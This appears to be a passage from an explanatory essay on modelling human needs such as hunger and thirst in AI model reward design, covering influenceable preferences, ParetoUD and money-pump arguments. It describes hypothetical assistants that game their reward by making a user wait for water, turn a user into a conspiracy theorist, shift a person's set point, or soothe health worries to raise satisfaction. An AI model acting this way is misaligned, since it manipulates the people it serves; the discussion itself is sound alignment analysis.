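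Suppose the assistant has learned only that drinking while thirsty is worth +1. It scores delaying the user's drink at +0.9 and preventing her thirst at 0, so it makes her wait, much as an animal rewarded only for its meals would go hungry on purpose. This mistake is easy to make because a log of drinks records the relief but not the waiting before it.

Even the complete homeostatic reward needs care when the assistant must weigh thirst against something else. Suppose bringing water now would interrupt Mara's work, which carries a penalty of 0.05, while waiting one step would let her drink during a natural break. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting scores −0.1, so the assistant brings the water. With γ = 0.99, waiting scores only −0.01, so the assistant waits and lets her get thirsty. A higher γ makes her thirst weigh less in the decision because the assistant counts the later relief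 almost in full.

A penalty of 1 for each step she spends thirsty would avoid this, since waiting would then score −1 for any γ. The two rewards are interchangeable only when drive is the only concern, so a designer who adds other goals has to choose deliberately how much weight to give thirst relative to work.

### When the assistant can change what people want

Delaying water raises Mara's need for it, and an assistant might also change her values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a model that can describe both, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. In this model, a person has a "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

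Each R_θ can score any moment, including moments when the person is in a different cognitive state. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge energizes her, and without one she becomes or stays tired. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

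Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could pursue. The table applies them to a tired Diana when the trainer has three chances to nudge her.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Nudge her? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana as she is at each step | Yes |
| Final reward | Diana as she is at the end | Yes |
| Initial reward | Diana as she is at the start | No |
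| Natural shifts reward | Diana as she would have been without the trainer | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Diana at each step, with no influence allowed | No |
| Myopic reward | Diana now, ignoring later steps | No |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Diana the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Diana, compared with inaction | No |

Under real-time reward, three nudges score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving her alone scores 30. With only two chances, nudging scores 0 and leaving her alone scores 20. The right action therefore depends on how far ahead the trainer looks.

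Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same numbers for Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob objects beforehand and wants more conspiracy theories afterwards. Anyone who thinks the assistant should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone has to justify the difference with something other than the numbers.

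Judging everything by a person's initial values doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that follows his initial values makes him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. This is perfect by his original standard, but by his new one, which includes the anxiety, his situation scores −5, compared with −1 before the assistant stepped in.

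In homeostatic terms, the assistant has moved Charlie's set point. Yoshida and colleagues note that a body may also adjust its own set points. A model of needs should include those adjustments, but an assistant shouldn't change the set point to improve its score.

### Hunger or a change in values?

Hunger affects how people judge food, so it could count as part of θ. Carroll and colleagues leave this open, but they think it reasonable not to treat satiation as a change in the reward function. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another has hardly changed their values.

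The choice matters a great deal under ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability), which permits a plan only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function. It then rejects any permitted plan if another permitted plan is better under some reward functions and worse under none. Suppose a meal is worth 5 to Mara when she is hungry and −1 when she is full. If hungry Mara and full Mara have separate reward functions that each apply to the whole day, every meal scores −1 under full Mara's function, so the assistant may never feed her. If hunger is part of the state, a single reward function gives a meal a score of 5 when she is hungry, so the assistant can feed her then.

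Inaction always satisfies ParetoUD's first condition, but the second condition rules it out when every reward function prefers some other permitted plan, as with a meal for a hungry person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Its broader criticism, that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, still applies to cases like Diana's.

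Moving θ into the state doesn't resolve those cases. Carroll and colleagues argue that the most straightforward reading of such a model evaluates each moment by the person's state at that moment. This is real-time reward again, and an assistant optimizing it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. So the assistant needs some way to tell which changes it can safely treat as changes in state.

One test is to ask the person, in each state, what should happen in both states. Mara says, whether she is hungry or full, that she should eat when hungry and not when full, so hunger passes the test. Diana gives different answers when tired and when energized about what the trainer should do when she is tired, so someone has to decide which answer counts. Carroll and colleagues attribute a similar test to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which a nudge is acceptable only if the person judges it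 beneficial both before and after it.

People can fail the test by mistake, since someone who is full may mispredict what they will want when hungry. An assistant should therefore remind the person what the other condition was like and check whether the disagreement remains. The test also works best for conditions that come and go on their own, because once an assistant has permanently changed someone, it can no longer consult them as they were before.

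Many assistants try to separate passing states from lasting preferences by counting evidence. *Affective Agent* (2026), a system for wearable devices, treats a preference as learned only after 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity. This guards against hasty conclusions, but if all the feedback came late in the afternoon, the system could still mistake hunger for a lasting taste. Requiring feedback from different times of day, or at different intervals after meals, would help more than raising the minimum.

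Memory systems can make the opposite mistake of treating a satisfied need as a changed preference. *HabitusMem* (2026) labels each claim about a user as active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request. If Mara turns down a sandwich an hour after lunch, her assistant shouldn't mark her liking for sandwiches as superseded. Real changes in preference usually have a different time course from hunger, which follows a daily cycle and leaves a person's other preferences mostly unchanged. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates six months of simulated conversation in which life events alter preferences and the effects spread, for instance from diet to restaurants to social plans.

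### Three harder cases

A smoker's craving builds after each cigarette and fades with the next, much like hunger. But a smoker who wants to quit tells the assistant, when calm, not to order cigarettes during a craving, then asks for them when the craving comes. These requests conflict over what the assistant should do during a craving, so a regular rise and fall isn't enough to make craving an ordinary need.

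A fixed reward can still be useful here, because smoking keeps the craving alive. Suppose a regular smoker has an average drive of 1 every day, while quitting brings a drive of 3 for ten days and 0 after that. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, quitting reduces the discounted sum of drives by 71%. With a factor of 0.95, it raises the sum by 20%. Even an assistant that models the need perfectly would therefore recommend quitting or smoking depending on how much weight it gives to the future. This calculation leaves out the pleasure of smoking and the damage to health. Someone has to choose the weight, and the smoker may choose differently when calm than when craving.

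Boredom is harder to classify, because it may reflect what else a person could be doing rather than a shortage of anything. If Mara gets bored with a report at 3:00, she might agree, whether bored or rested, that she should take a break and come back to it. Her assistant can then treat the boredom as state. If she has found the work dull for months, even after a weekend off, a break won't fix it, and she may want a different job. An assistant that responds to each complaint with a new distraction would never find out whether she does. It could also repeat the mistake with the water by learning that relief from boredom is valuable and arranging for her to be bored more often.

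Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and so asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant that follows her initial values refuses, perhaps long after she has good reason to change her mind. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health so that she enjoys unhealthy food without guilt.

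Suppose Alice chose the diet after lunch and asks for fast food just before dinner. An assistant with a model of her hunger could instead offer a healthy meal an hour earlier. She might accept this whether she is full or hungry, and the conflict might not arise. If she still wants to drop the diet when she is full, and says so again the next day, hunger is no longer a good explanation. She could also decide in advance how to cancel the diet, such as by confirming the cancellation after a meal.

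Loosening the rule whenever Alice moves away from it would be risky. In a simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an assistant aligned with a user's past values holds the user back after social norms shift, and weakening the assistant's influence helps the user adapt. That approach suits a lasting shift, but an assistant that mistook hunger for one would give up on Alice's diet every evening.

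### Is it incoherent to want food, then water?

A person who chooses food over water at noon and water over food at 1:00 can look inconsistent. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) explains why some inconsistencies cost people money. Suppose someone prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. They start with A, trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay a small sum to get A back. They are back where they started with less money, and they would pay to repeat the cycle.

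Food for a hungry person and food for a full person are different outcomes, and a single reward function can rank all such outcomes, so wanting food and later water isn't a cycle of this kind. If Mara buys a sandwich, eats it and then buys a drink, she has met a different need with each purchase.

She can still lose money if she ignores how her state will change. Suppose she has a drink voucher that she can use only at 2:00. At noon she is hungry, so she pays 10 cents to exchange it for a food voucher. At 1:00 she is thirsty and pays another 10 cents to change it back, so she has spent 20 cents to end up with the voucher she started with. Her hunger at noon was irrelevant to a voucher for 2:00, and she would have seen this if she had applied a fixed reward to a correct prediction of her needs. An assistant could prevent the loss by asking what she expects to want at 2:00.

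John Wentworth once argued, more radically, that a system can resist exploitation without a single utility function over external outcomes. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth later wrote with David Lorell, restates the argument with a pizza eater who prefers anchovy when holding anchovy and mushroom when holding mushroom. This eater refuses to trade in either direction, so nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades. No utility function over toppings describes it, because its preferences depend on how it reached its current state. Wentworth proposed modeling such a system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The main example was financial markets, since traders' holdings depend on past trades.

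A single drive function scores every combination of hunger and thirst, so Mara's preferences are complete and explaining her hunger doesn't require modeling her as a committee. The committee model fits better when an agent's modes have separate rewards and no common scale.

Wentworth and Lorell now reject the earlier conclusion because the subagents could do better by making a deal. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. John therefore blocks a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni. If each agrees to drop his veto with a suitable probability, pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely, while the chance of anchovy stays the same, so both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such committees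 will tend to turn themselves into a single utility maximizer.

They acknowledge that John and David might not agree on terms if they expected different offers, and that their model assumes the two look ahead when signing the deal but not when trading. When modes take turns, the "explore" mode also can't bargain with a "water" mode that isn't active, so the deal would have to come from evolution or training.

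Others deny that incomplete preferences lead to losses. In the usual argument that they do, someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar. They might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar short. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that they can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down. This policy doesn't require them to act against their preferences, as long as they know which offers are coming and can plan ahead.

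*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a similar result for choices under uncertainty and argues that such an agent needn't become a single utility maximizer over time. Its example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water and picks one arbitrarily. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule hasn't come to prefer hay. Similarly, the mice that kept choosing food for many trials in a row may not have come to prefer it.

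Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow the policy at the second choice. The egg with the dollar is no longer on offer, so it is unclear why having turned it down should matter. Past choices can matter to someone whose needs have changed because those choices affected the body, but in this example only the person's memory has changed.

An assistant can use the policy without settling that dispute. If Mara gave up a 7:00 table for a concert ticket and is about to trade the ticket for a worse table at the same restaurant, her assistant can remind her of the first table. She may now be hungry enough to accept any table, or she may decide to keep the ticket.
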